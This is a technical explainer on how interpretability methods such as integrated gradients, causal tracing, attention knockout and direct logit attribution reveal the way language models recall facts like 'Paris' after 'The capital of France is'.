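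But $F$ is not linear, and the estimate fails where $F$ is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is also zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

A similar problem occurs when a language model gives its prediction a probability close to 1. The derivative of $\log P(\text{Paris})$ with respect to the logit of "Paris" is $1 - P(\text{Paris})$, which is 0.10 at a probability of 0.90 and only 0.001 at 0.999. This shrinking gradient is one reason to use the logit as $F$ instead.

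### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spot by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In this formula, $i$ indexes the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. For text, they suggest a baseline of zero vectors. The model receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the real prompt at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output.

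The example with two tokens also covers the two mentions of France. Let the output be $a + b$, capped at 1, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows add up to 1, the difference between the output on the real input and on the baseline. For integrated gradients this always holds, and the property is called completeness:

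$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 on the prompt and 0.0001 on the baseline, the scores of the five tokens must add up to 9.1, the difference in natural log probability. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Huang and Chan used 16, which took 6.45 seconds per review, about ten times as long as gradient times input.

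Completeness fixes the sum of the inputs' scores but not how that sum is divided among them. For an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

The baseline matters at least as much. With "The capital of Italy is" as the baseline, every token except "France" has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and so scores exactly zero, even "capital". The scores therefore explain why the model's output differs between the two countries, but not why it named a city at all.

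### Why "Paris" and not "Rome"

Another way to separate these questions is to keep the prompt and change the output that the score explains. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, compare the predicted token $y_t$ with an alternative $y_f$, called the foil. For leave-one-out, with $q$ as the model's output for a token, the contrastive score is

$$S^*_i = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

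The gradient version simply takes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. Invented logits for the running example show the effect.

| Prompt | Paris | Rome | beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| "capital" masked | 11 | 5.5 | 9 |
| "France" masked | 9 | 9 | 8 |

"Capital" scores 4 and "France" scores 6 when only the logit of "Paris" is measured, so both look important. With "Rome" as the foil, "capital" drops to 0.5 because masking it lowers the logits of both cities almost equally, while "France" stays at 6. With "beautiful" as the foil, "capital" scores 5. The model uses "capital" to predict a city and "France" to determine which one.

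Yin and Neubig's example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain gradient times input tends to give the most credit to the last token, "from", which mostly determines the form of the next word. Comparing "barking" with the foil "crying" makes "dog" stand out, and comparing it with "walking" makes "stop" stand out.

They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, using a simple rule to mark the word that decides the correct form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the rule marks "teenagers". For GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), contrastive scores generally matched the marked words better than plain scores did, and some plain scores did no better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the prediction.

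The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. None of these tests concerned facts, so the case for using contrastive scores on factual recall depends on the logic of the comparison, which seems sound as long as the foil is an answer of the same kind.

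### HETA: adding second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements into one score for the influence of token $i$ on a target token $x_T$:

$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, I_i\big)$$

The gate $M_T[i]$ is a form of attention rollout that counts only paths ending at the position of the prediction and accounts for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ measures how much masking token $i$ changes the whole distribution over next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

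The curvature term is there because gradients vanish where the function is flat. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is zero until its two inputs add up to more than 2. At an input of (0, 0), the gradient is zero, and so are integrated gradients from a baseline of (−1, −1). But the second derivative at (0, 0) is also zero, so the curvature term would miss the effect too. Integrated gradients are correct here, since the output is the same at both ends of the path and there is no change to divide between the inputs.

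The curvature term also takes the most computation. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian) would have about 4.4 trillion entries. HETA avoids building this table by estimating the curvature term from the Hessian's products with random vectors. As written, the estimate covers only second derivatives within each token's own embedding, so it leaves out interactions between tokens.

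Even so, processing 1,000 examples on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J took 455 seconds and up to 53 gigabytes of memory. Approximations, including splitting the text into windows, cut this to 245 seconds and 32 gigabytes. The timing is rough, because Pramanik and colleagues report the same 455 seconds for inputs of 512 and 1,024 tokens. They also tested Qwen2.5-3B, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium and Llama-3.1-70B.

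HETA's scores are never negative, and its masking term responds to any change in the output distribution, so a token that makes "Paris" less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. This is a drawback when explaining why a model predicted "Paris", and more computing power won't fix it.

### Testing scores by deletion and insertion

No one knows each token's true influence, so researchers test the scores by removing or adding tokens and tracking the prediction. A deletion test removes tokens in order of score, highest first. In the invented example, removing "France" first lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.02, while removing "The" first probably hardly changes it. An insertion test starts from an empty or blanked prompt and adds tokens back in the same order, so a good ranking restores the prediction early. Plotting the probability at each step gives a curve,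 and the area under it summarizes the test in one number.

Huang and Chan ran both tests on three classification tasks, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's label differed from the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, the deletion test averaged 0.286 for value zeroing, 0.276 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.245 for integrated gradients and 0.231 for random scores, where higher is better. Integrated gradients may have done worse than raw attention because it used only 16 steps, fewer than its inventors recommend. Value zeroing has an advantage because the test repeats much the same operation that produced its scores.

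The damage to the text can also lower the prediction's score. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on tests of this kind because they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from unnatural inputs, a faulty model or a poor attribution method.

Zhao and Aletras proposed a softer version of these tests in 2023, and Zhao and Shan adapted it to generative models in 2024. Both of the soft tests blank token embeddings at random. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much of the prediction remains. Soft-NC removes each token with that same probability and measures how much the prediction changes.

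Huang and Chan found that this design favors methods that give generally higher scores. The expected number of tokens kept in Soft-NS is the sum of the scores, so these methods keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, value zeroing kept about 8 words, integrated gradients 18 and random scores 80. Random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, ahead of every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and got 0.138. Integrated gradients, the next best, got 0.089.

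Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a set retaining probability $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives five tokens the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them the square roots of those scores, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 1.15 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.9. At $\pi = 0.38$, the correction takes the square root of the first set of scores and leaves the second unchanged, so the two methods give equal scores, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the curves.

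After the correction, random scores ranked last on the film reviews in the Soft-NS test for both Llama and Mistral. No method did best overall on that test. In the corrected Soft-NC test, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but Huang and Chan had used the same measures to choose its number of layers for each dataset. Random scores still beat at least two established methods in the Soft-NC test, which suggests that the test remains noisy or that those methods are weaker than commonly believed.

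HETA's most striking results come from the older soft tests, which have this flaw. On a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC for GPT-J, against 2.05 for the next best method. Without the correction, we can't tell how much of that gap is due to the number of tokens removed. With the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 on ordinary deletion, against 0.59 for the next best method, and 0.51 on insertion, against 0.49.

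Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer, and measured how much of the score fell on that passage. They report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J, but by their own definition the measure can't exceed 1. The safest reading is that HETA ranks tokens slightly better than the other methods but takes considerably more computation.

### Equal scores for different routes

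Even a perfect set of scores would not show how the influence travelled through the model. Sundararajan and colleagues build this limit into their requirement of implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly rules out any dependence on the model's implementation. Leave-one-out and gradient times input also meet this requirement.

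One model might complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first computing Texas, while another might link Dallas directly to Austin. If their outputs agree on every prompt, a score based only on outputs will be the same for "Dallas" in both. HETA also uses attention inside the model, but it still returns one number per token, and Pramanik and colleagues leave circuit tracing to other work. Answers of several tokens complicate scoring further, because "Kuala" is itself an input when the model predicts "Lumpur".

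Masking "capital" can change the prediction because the word's content is missing, or because heads at the position of "is" now attend less to "France". Huang and Chan also run a variant of their test in which they save the attention weights from the original run and reuse them on the altered prompt, which leaves mainly the effect of the missing content. This variant still covers all heads and layers at once, so it can't show at which layer information from "France" reached the position of "is", or whether it passed through another token first.

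## Blocking attention to see how subject and relation reach the answer

Researchers intervene partway through the model's computation to find the layer at which information from "France" reaches the position of "is". They can replace an internal vector with one from another run (activation patching) or block one position from attending to another (attention knockout). The best-known account of factual recall comes from experiments of both kinds on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

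### Causal tracing: restoring one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, so the model will probably answer wrongly. The third run has the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researchers put the saved clean vector back and let the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector held information the answer needed. The measure is called the indirect effect:

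$$\text{IE}(x_i^{\ell}) = P_{\text{noise, } x_i^{\ell} \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single vector helped most at two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is no surprise, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there after layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had taken away. (An appendix to the paper puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would be a gain of 6.5 points.)

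Meng and colleagues separated the effects of the MLPs and attention by restoring the outputs of one or the other over ten neighbouring layers. They restored several layers at once because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

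A peak at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 stores the fact, because a restored vector already includes the output of all the clean layers below it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The peak also depends on subjects that have several tokens. With a one-token subject such as "France", restoring the clean embedding before the first layer removes all the noise, so the effect is complete from the start and shrinks only once later layers have finished using that position. With "Space Needle", restoring "Needle" at an early layer leaves the noise on "Space". The vector at "Needle" can restore the answer by itself only after attention has brought in the rest of the name.

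The last subject token isn't always the decisive one either. In the traces for "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", the vectors at "Mitsubishi" and "Windows" had the strong effects.

Using noise to corrupt the subject also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL and replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The MLP peak near layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that real text never produces, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. Part of the gap may also arise because a swap preserves some information about the subject. Both subjects here are European landmarks, so a component that responds only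 to "landmark" gives the same output in both runs, and patching it has no effect.

### Attention knockout: blocking one connection

Causal tracing finds vectors that hold enough information to restore an answer. Geva and colleagues designed attention knockout to test when that information moves to the answer position, which causal tracing doesn't show.

Suppose a model with 28 layers gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is". The experimenter chooses a window of layers, say 16 to 20. In every head of those layers, the experimenter sets the mask entry for the row of "is" (position 5) and the column of "France" (position 4) to minus infinity:

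$$m_{5,4}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h \text{ and for } \ell = 16, \dots, 20$$

As with causal masking, the attention weight becomes exactly zero. Nothing else in the model changes directly. The position of "is" can still attend to itself and to "The", "capital" and "of", the vector at "France" is updated as usual, and the layers outside the window work normally. The experimenter then runs the prompt again and calculates the relative change in the probability of the answer:

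$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{blocked}} - P_{\text{intact}}}{P_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.90 to 0.36, the relative change is −60%. Moving the window up one layer at a time gives a curve with one value per layer. When the subject has several tokens, the experimenter blocks all of their columns together.

The window covers several layers because information can easily bypass a block in only one. If the heads in layer 16 can't read from "France", the heads in layer 17 may still read much the same information from it.

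Causal tracing therefore shows where information is located, and knockout shows where it moves. Causal tracing also tests for sufficiency, by corrupting the input and checking whether restoring a vector recovers the answer, while knockout tests for necessity, by blocking a connection on a clean input and checking whether the answer is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic gates to show how the two kinds of test can disagree. If two heads both supply "Paris" and either is enough, blocking one changes nothing, but restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. If the answer needs one head to supply "capital" and another to supply "France", blocking either head loses the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

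### The relation reaches the answer position before the subject

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of simple facts. They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. Each window covered 9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model. In separate runs, they blocked the answer position from attending to the subject, to the relation ("The", "capital" and "of" in the running example), or to itself.

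Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60% in both models. Blocking attention to the relation cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The answer position therefore seems to receive information from the relation first and from the subject later. This order was the same whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or after other words.

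A finer test on GPT-2 XL blocked attention to all but one of the subject tokens. The model usually kept its prediction if the last subject token was the one left open, but the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if that token was blocked. Causal tracing also peaks at the last subject token, which makes sense because, under causal masking, it is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name.

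Part of these drops has little to do with facts, because blocking attention to the first position in the prompt lowered the probability substantially whichever token was there. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without ever blocking the first position, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the relation had lowered the probability by about 20%, but now lowered it by less than 5%. The main peaks for subject and relation stayed at different layers, so the finding about their order still stands, but the 60% figure overstates how much of the effect is due to the subject. In "The capital of France is", the first token belongs to the relation, so the relation's figure would be inflated instead.

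The relation's route also seems to be more spread out across layers. Blocking the relation in any single layer of GPT-2 XL made no noticeable difference. Blocking wider windows of layers caused larger falls for both subject and relation, partly because it disrupts more of the model.

### Enrichment at the last subject token

Geva and colleagues next examined what the vector at the last subject token contains. They multiplied it by the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the list from GPT-2 XL at layer 25 includes "Jr", "senior" and "era". By layer 35 it includes "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

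To measure this on many subjects, they introduced the attributes rate. For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, removed common words and word fragments, and kept the remaining tokens, about 1,150 per subject, as candidate attributes. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens that are among these candidates. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the answer position. The average of the subject's initial embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers in between must add most of the information.

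The attributes rate is a rough measure, because any word in the paragraphs counts. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", and a mention of a state visit would be enough to make "Bangkok" an attribute. The final matrix also works less well on vectors from lower layers, so some of the rise could occur only because the vectors become easier to read. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole trend, since the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the method works better.

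They then looked for the source of the added information by zeroing the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token. Removing the early MLPs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% (from 50% to 6%, for example). Removing ten layers of output is drastic, but doing the same to attention lowered the rate by less than 30%. The difference suggests that MLPs are the main source of enrichment, the build-up of information about the subject at its last token. The early layers also matter more here than in the results of Meng and colleagues, where the effect peaked in the middle layers.

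### Extraction by attention

If the vector at "France" encodes Paris, the French language and the euro, the model still has to select Paris when asked for the capital. To see where this happens, Geva and colleagues applied the same vocabulary projection to each layer's attention output at the answer position. They counted an extraction event when the highest-scoring token matched the model's final prediction.

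In GPT-2 XL, attention produced at least one extraction event in 68.2% of queries, and MLPs did so in 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Some queries count toward both rates because an MLP promoted the answer after attention had already done so. Extraction events were concentrated in the layers where blocking attention to the subject hurt the prediction most, which suggests that the information moving in those layers is the answer or something close to it.

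Blocking parts of the prompt changed how often attention extracted the answer:

| What the answer position can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only the first position | 0% | 0% |

In both models, most extractions depend on access to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, access to the last subject token and the answer position preserved more extractions than access to all the subject tokens, and Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is concentrated at those two positions. In GPT-J, access to all the subject tokens preserved more, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. About 30% of queries still had an extraction event with the subject blocked. The model may have predicted some of those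 answers from the relation alone, or information about the subject may have reached the answer position through another token.

The answer's rank in the subject's vector implies that attention does more than copy, at least in these extraction events. A head that passed on the vector at "France" unchanged could extract "Paris" only if "Paris" were already the highest-scoring token in that vector. Geva and colleagues found that the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas its rank in the attention output was 1 by definition. Attention had therefore moved the answer past roughly a thousand other tokens on average, many of them presumably other facts about the same subject. In the account of Meng and colleagues, by contrast, the MLPs recall the facts and attention copies them.

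A few very low-ranked answers could distort the average, though. The vector at "France" may also hold "Paris" in a form that a head's value matrix can read but the vocabulary projection can't. In that case, the head would be converting information that was already specific, as well as or instead of picking one attribute out of many. The heads' weights also seem to contain some of the facts. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer, as with "iPod" and "Apple".

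Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment by giving the upper attention layers earlier versions of the subject's vectors, from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens had a weaker effect, so their vectors seem to be ready very early. A version of gradient times input, applied at every layer, gave similar results. The subject's positions mattered for the prediction until about two thirds of the way up the model, while the relation's positions mattered mainly in the first few layers.

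Geva and colleagues combine these results into an account with three steps. For "The capital of France is", it goes as follows:

1. Enrichment: early MLPs add facts about France to the vector at "France".
2. Passing on the relation: attention carries information about "capital" to the position of "is".
3. Extraction: in higher layers, attention at "is" uses the relation to read "Paris" out of the enriched vector at "France".

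In the running example, a model could depart from this if an early head carried "capital" to the position of "France". The MLPs there could then promote Paris from the start, and the vector at "France" would hold the answer to this particular question instead of a general collection of facts. The main knockout experiment wouldn't detect this, because it blocks attention only from the answer position.

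### Four weaknesses of knockout

Information can leak around a block. In "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" can take in information about Beats Music in a low layer, and "by" can later get it from "owned" without attending to the subject. In "The capital of France is", no token comes between "France" and "is" to relay the information, but it can still pass directly in any layer that isn't blocked. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and block several layers at once to reduce it. A large fall is therefore good evidence that something about the blocked connections mattered, while a small fall is weak evidence that the subject didn't.

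Masking also changes the weights on the positions that stay open. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that a mask of minus infinity has the same effect as setting the blocked weight to zero and rescaling the rest so that they add up to 1. If $c$ is the blocked position, the other weights become

$$\alpha'_{i,j} = \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1 - \alpha_{i,c}}$$

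The invented head from earlier has weights of 0.80 on "The", 0.05 on "capital" and 0.15 on "France". Blocking "France" divides the other weights by 0.85, which is a small change. Blocking "The", the attention sink, divides them by 0.20, so the weight on "France" rises from 0.15 to 0.75 and the length of its contribution rises from 0.60 to 3.00. A block meant to remove one token's content therefore also makes the rest of the head's output five times as large. This could be one reason blocking the first position did so much damage whichever token was there.

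Value zeroing avoids the rescaling. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set a token's value vector to zero and left that layer's queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. Geva and colleagues describe this as having the same blocking effect as knockout, but the two can give different results. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared them on the start-of-text marker in a model that controls a robot. On average, knockout changed the immediate output of the attention layers more than value zeroing did, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting states. Because the experiment didn't test factual recall, it shows only that the choice of method can matter. Running both methods on the same facts would show how much of the fall comes from rescaling.

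Other components can compensate for a blocked connection, so knockout may understate what the connection normally does. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost effect. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found alternative sets of layers that could produce the same fact.

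Another limitation is that Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers to one-step questions, so their results can't show what is distinctive about correct recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the attention contribution from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B. It was large in the middle layers for correct answers, but also large for one class of wrong answers. A strong connection from the subject to the answer position is therefore a sign that the model used the subject, but the answer may still be false. In the two-step question, blocking attention to "Dallas" would probably make "Austin" less likely whether the model retrieved the answer or composed it.

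These results are from 2023 and come from two models that were already old. They hold only partly in later models. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found that Llama 3 and Mistral share GPT-2's general pattern. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs at the last subject token. The order in which subject and relation reach the answer may also be less general than the importance of the subject. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which applied knockout to English and non-English prompts, blocking the subject and blocking the relation both did the most damage in layers 10 to 20.

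## What attention heads carry from each token

Blocking attention from "is" to "France" can show that the prediction of "Paris" depends on that connection, but not what information passes through it. The heads could be carrying "Paris" itself, a mixture of facts about France, or only the information that the subject is a country. To find out, researchers convert each head's output into changes in the logits, a method called direct logit attribution.

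### From a head's output to a logit

The method works because the final vector at the answer position is a sum of component outputs. Multiplying a sum by the final matrix gives the same logits as multiplying each part and adding the products, so each component has its own share of the logit of "Paris". For a head $h$ with output $a_h$ at the answer position, the share for a candidate token $w$ is

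$$\text{DLA}_h(w) = \frac{a_h \cdot u_w}{\sigma}$$

Here $u_w$ is the column of the final matrix for $w$, and $\sigma$ is the number that the final normalization step divides the whole vector by. Since only differences between logits matter, researchers usually subtract the average over the vocabulary.

The head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions, which means that its share can be split again. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this to measure how much a head at answer position $i$ contributes to a logit from each source position $j$:

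$$\text{DLA}_{h,j}(w) = \frac{\alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j) \cdot u_w}{\sigma}$$

The norm-based measure also uses the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ and the transformed value vector $f(x_j)$, but the dot product with $u_w$ accounts for direction as well as length. The invented head has a weight of 0.15 on "France". If $f(x_{\text{France}}) \cdot u_{\text{Paris}} / \sigma$ is 12, the head adds 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 to the logit of "Paris". If the corresponding value for "Lyon" is also 12, the head adds 1.8 to that logit too, so it doesn't favor one city over the other.

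The normalization step complicates this because $\sigma$ depends on the outputs of all the components. Researchers keep $\sigma$ at its value from the original run so that the shares add up to the logit. The same head output can still get a different share on another prompt. For example, if $\sigma$ rises from 10 to 12, a share of 2.0 becomes 1.67.

The method also measures only direct effects. An early head that carries "capital" to the position of "is" may add nothing to the logit of "Paris", even though later heads may need that information. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *InversionView* that direct logit attribution therefore suits only components that act directly on the output.

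Finally, the split is by position, and a position may hold information from other words. In "France has the capital city of", an early head can move information about France to the position of "city". A later head that attends to "city" will then seem to get its contribution from the relation, although part of it came from the subject.

### Subject heads and relation heads

Chughtai and colleagues applied the method to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of". They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. For each relation, they averaged each head's contribution to the right answer from the subject tokens and, separately, from the relation tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's contribution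 was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads extract the same attributes from a subject whichever attribute the prompt is about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues isolated what such heads extract by applying each head's value and output matrices to the vector at the last subject token, as if the head gave that token all its attention. One head promoted "Paris" and "France" for the Eiffel Tower, and "England" and "London" for Stephen Hawking. Another promoted "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum.

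Relation heads promote many candidates of the right kind without promoting the correct one more than the others. For the prompt about England's capital, the most important relation head promoted "city" most strongly, and its 50 highest-scoring tokens included London, Paris, Delhi, Dublin and Chicago. In the model's final output, "London" ranked first, but "Kuala Lumpur" still ranked 36th in the whole vocabulary.

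Chughtai and colleagues used patching to test whether these heads carry any information about the subject. They took two prompts with the same relation but different subjects, such as two athletes, and moved the outputs of the five most important relation heads from one run into the other. If the outputs had contained information about the athlete, the right sport should have become less likely, but on average it didn't. For questions about countries, the log-probability of the right answer didn't fall either, but its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly. The heads are therefore mostly independent of the subject, though the paper's claim that they don't depend on it even indirectly is a little too strong.

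Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation tokens. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", one mixed head added 1.18 to the logit of "France" from the subject tokens and 0.42 from the relation tokens. Like the relation heads, the MLPs at the answer position promote many candidates of the right kind, such as Niger, Georgia and Haiti for this prompt.

Chughtai and colleagues measured each group's importance in two ways. They calculated its share of the right answer's logit over all the prompts, excluding several components that lowered the logit. They also removed each group's direct contribution and measured how much the loss rose. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

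| Component | Mainly promotes | Share of the logit, all prompts | Rise in loss without it, capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% | 67% |
| Relation heads | Candidates of the right kind | 24% | 206% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 91% |
| MLPs | Candidates of the right kind | 30% | 223% |

The loss on capital cities was 1.41 with no heads removed, so a rise of 206% is equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from about 24% to about 1%. The relative importance of the subject heads and relation heads varies a lot between relations. Removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11% for questions about the main nutrient in a food, and removing the subject heads raised it by only 17% for questions about sports.

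Some of the contribution that the method assigns to relation tokens comes from the subject. To test this for mixed heads, Chughtai and colleagues stopped every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then checked where the right answer ranked in the relation tokens' contribution. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the rank got worse in 11, improved in 3 and stayed the same in 4. For the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to 16th in one head. They report an average fall of 167 places, but the average is 9 without one case in which the right answer already ranked below 22,000th.

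This movement of information seems to matter more in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, a head that attended only to the relation promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. The head had therefore been passing on information about the subject, even though the ratio alone would classify it as a relation head. They take this as a sign that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits, although their evidence comes from one head in a model only two and a half times as large.

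### How two incomplete answers add up

Chughtai and colleagues call factual recall additive because several components each raise the right answer's logit, and their sum identifies that answer more reliably than any one of them could alone. In an invented example, a subject head adds 2.0 to the logits of both "Paris" and "French", and a relation head adds 1.5 to both "Paris" and "Rome", so "Paris" gains the most, at 3.5.

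| | Paris | French | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability among the three | 74% | 16% | 10% |

The subject head alone supports "Paris" and "French" equally, and the relation head alone supports "Paris" and "Rome" equally. Only "Paris" gets support from both, and this requires no information to pass between the heads.

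Chughtai and colleagues speculate that combining several simple circuits is easier for a model than learning one with more steps. Small contributions to wrong answers also do little harm, as long as the right answer still scores much higher.

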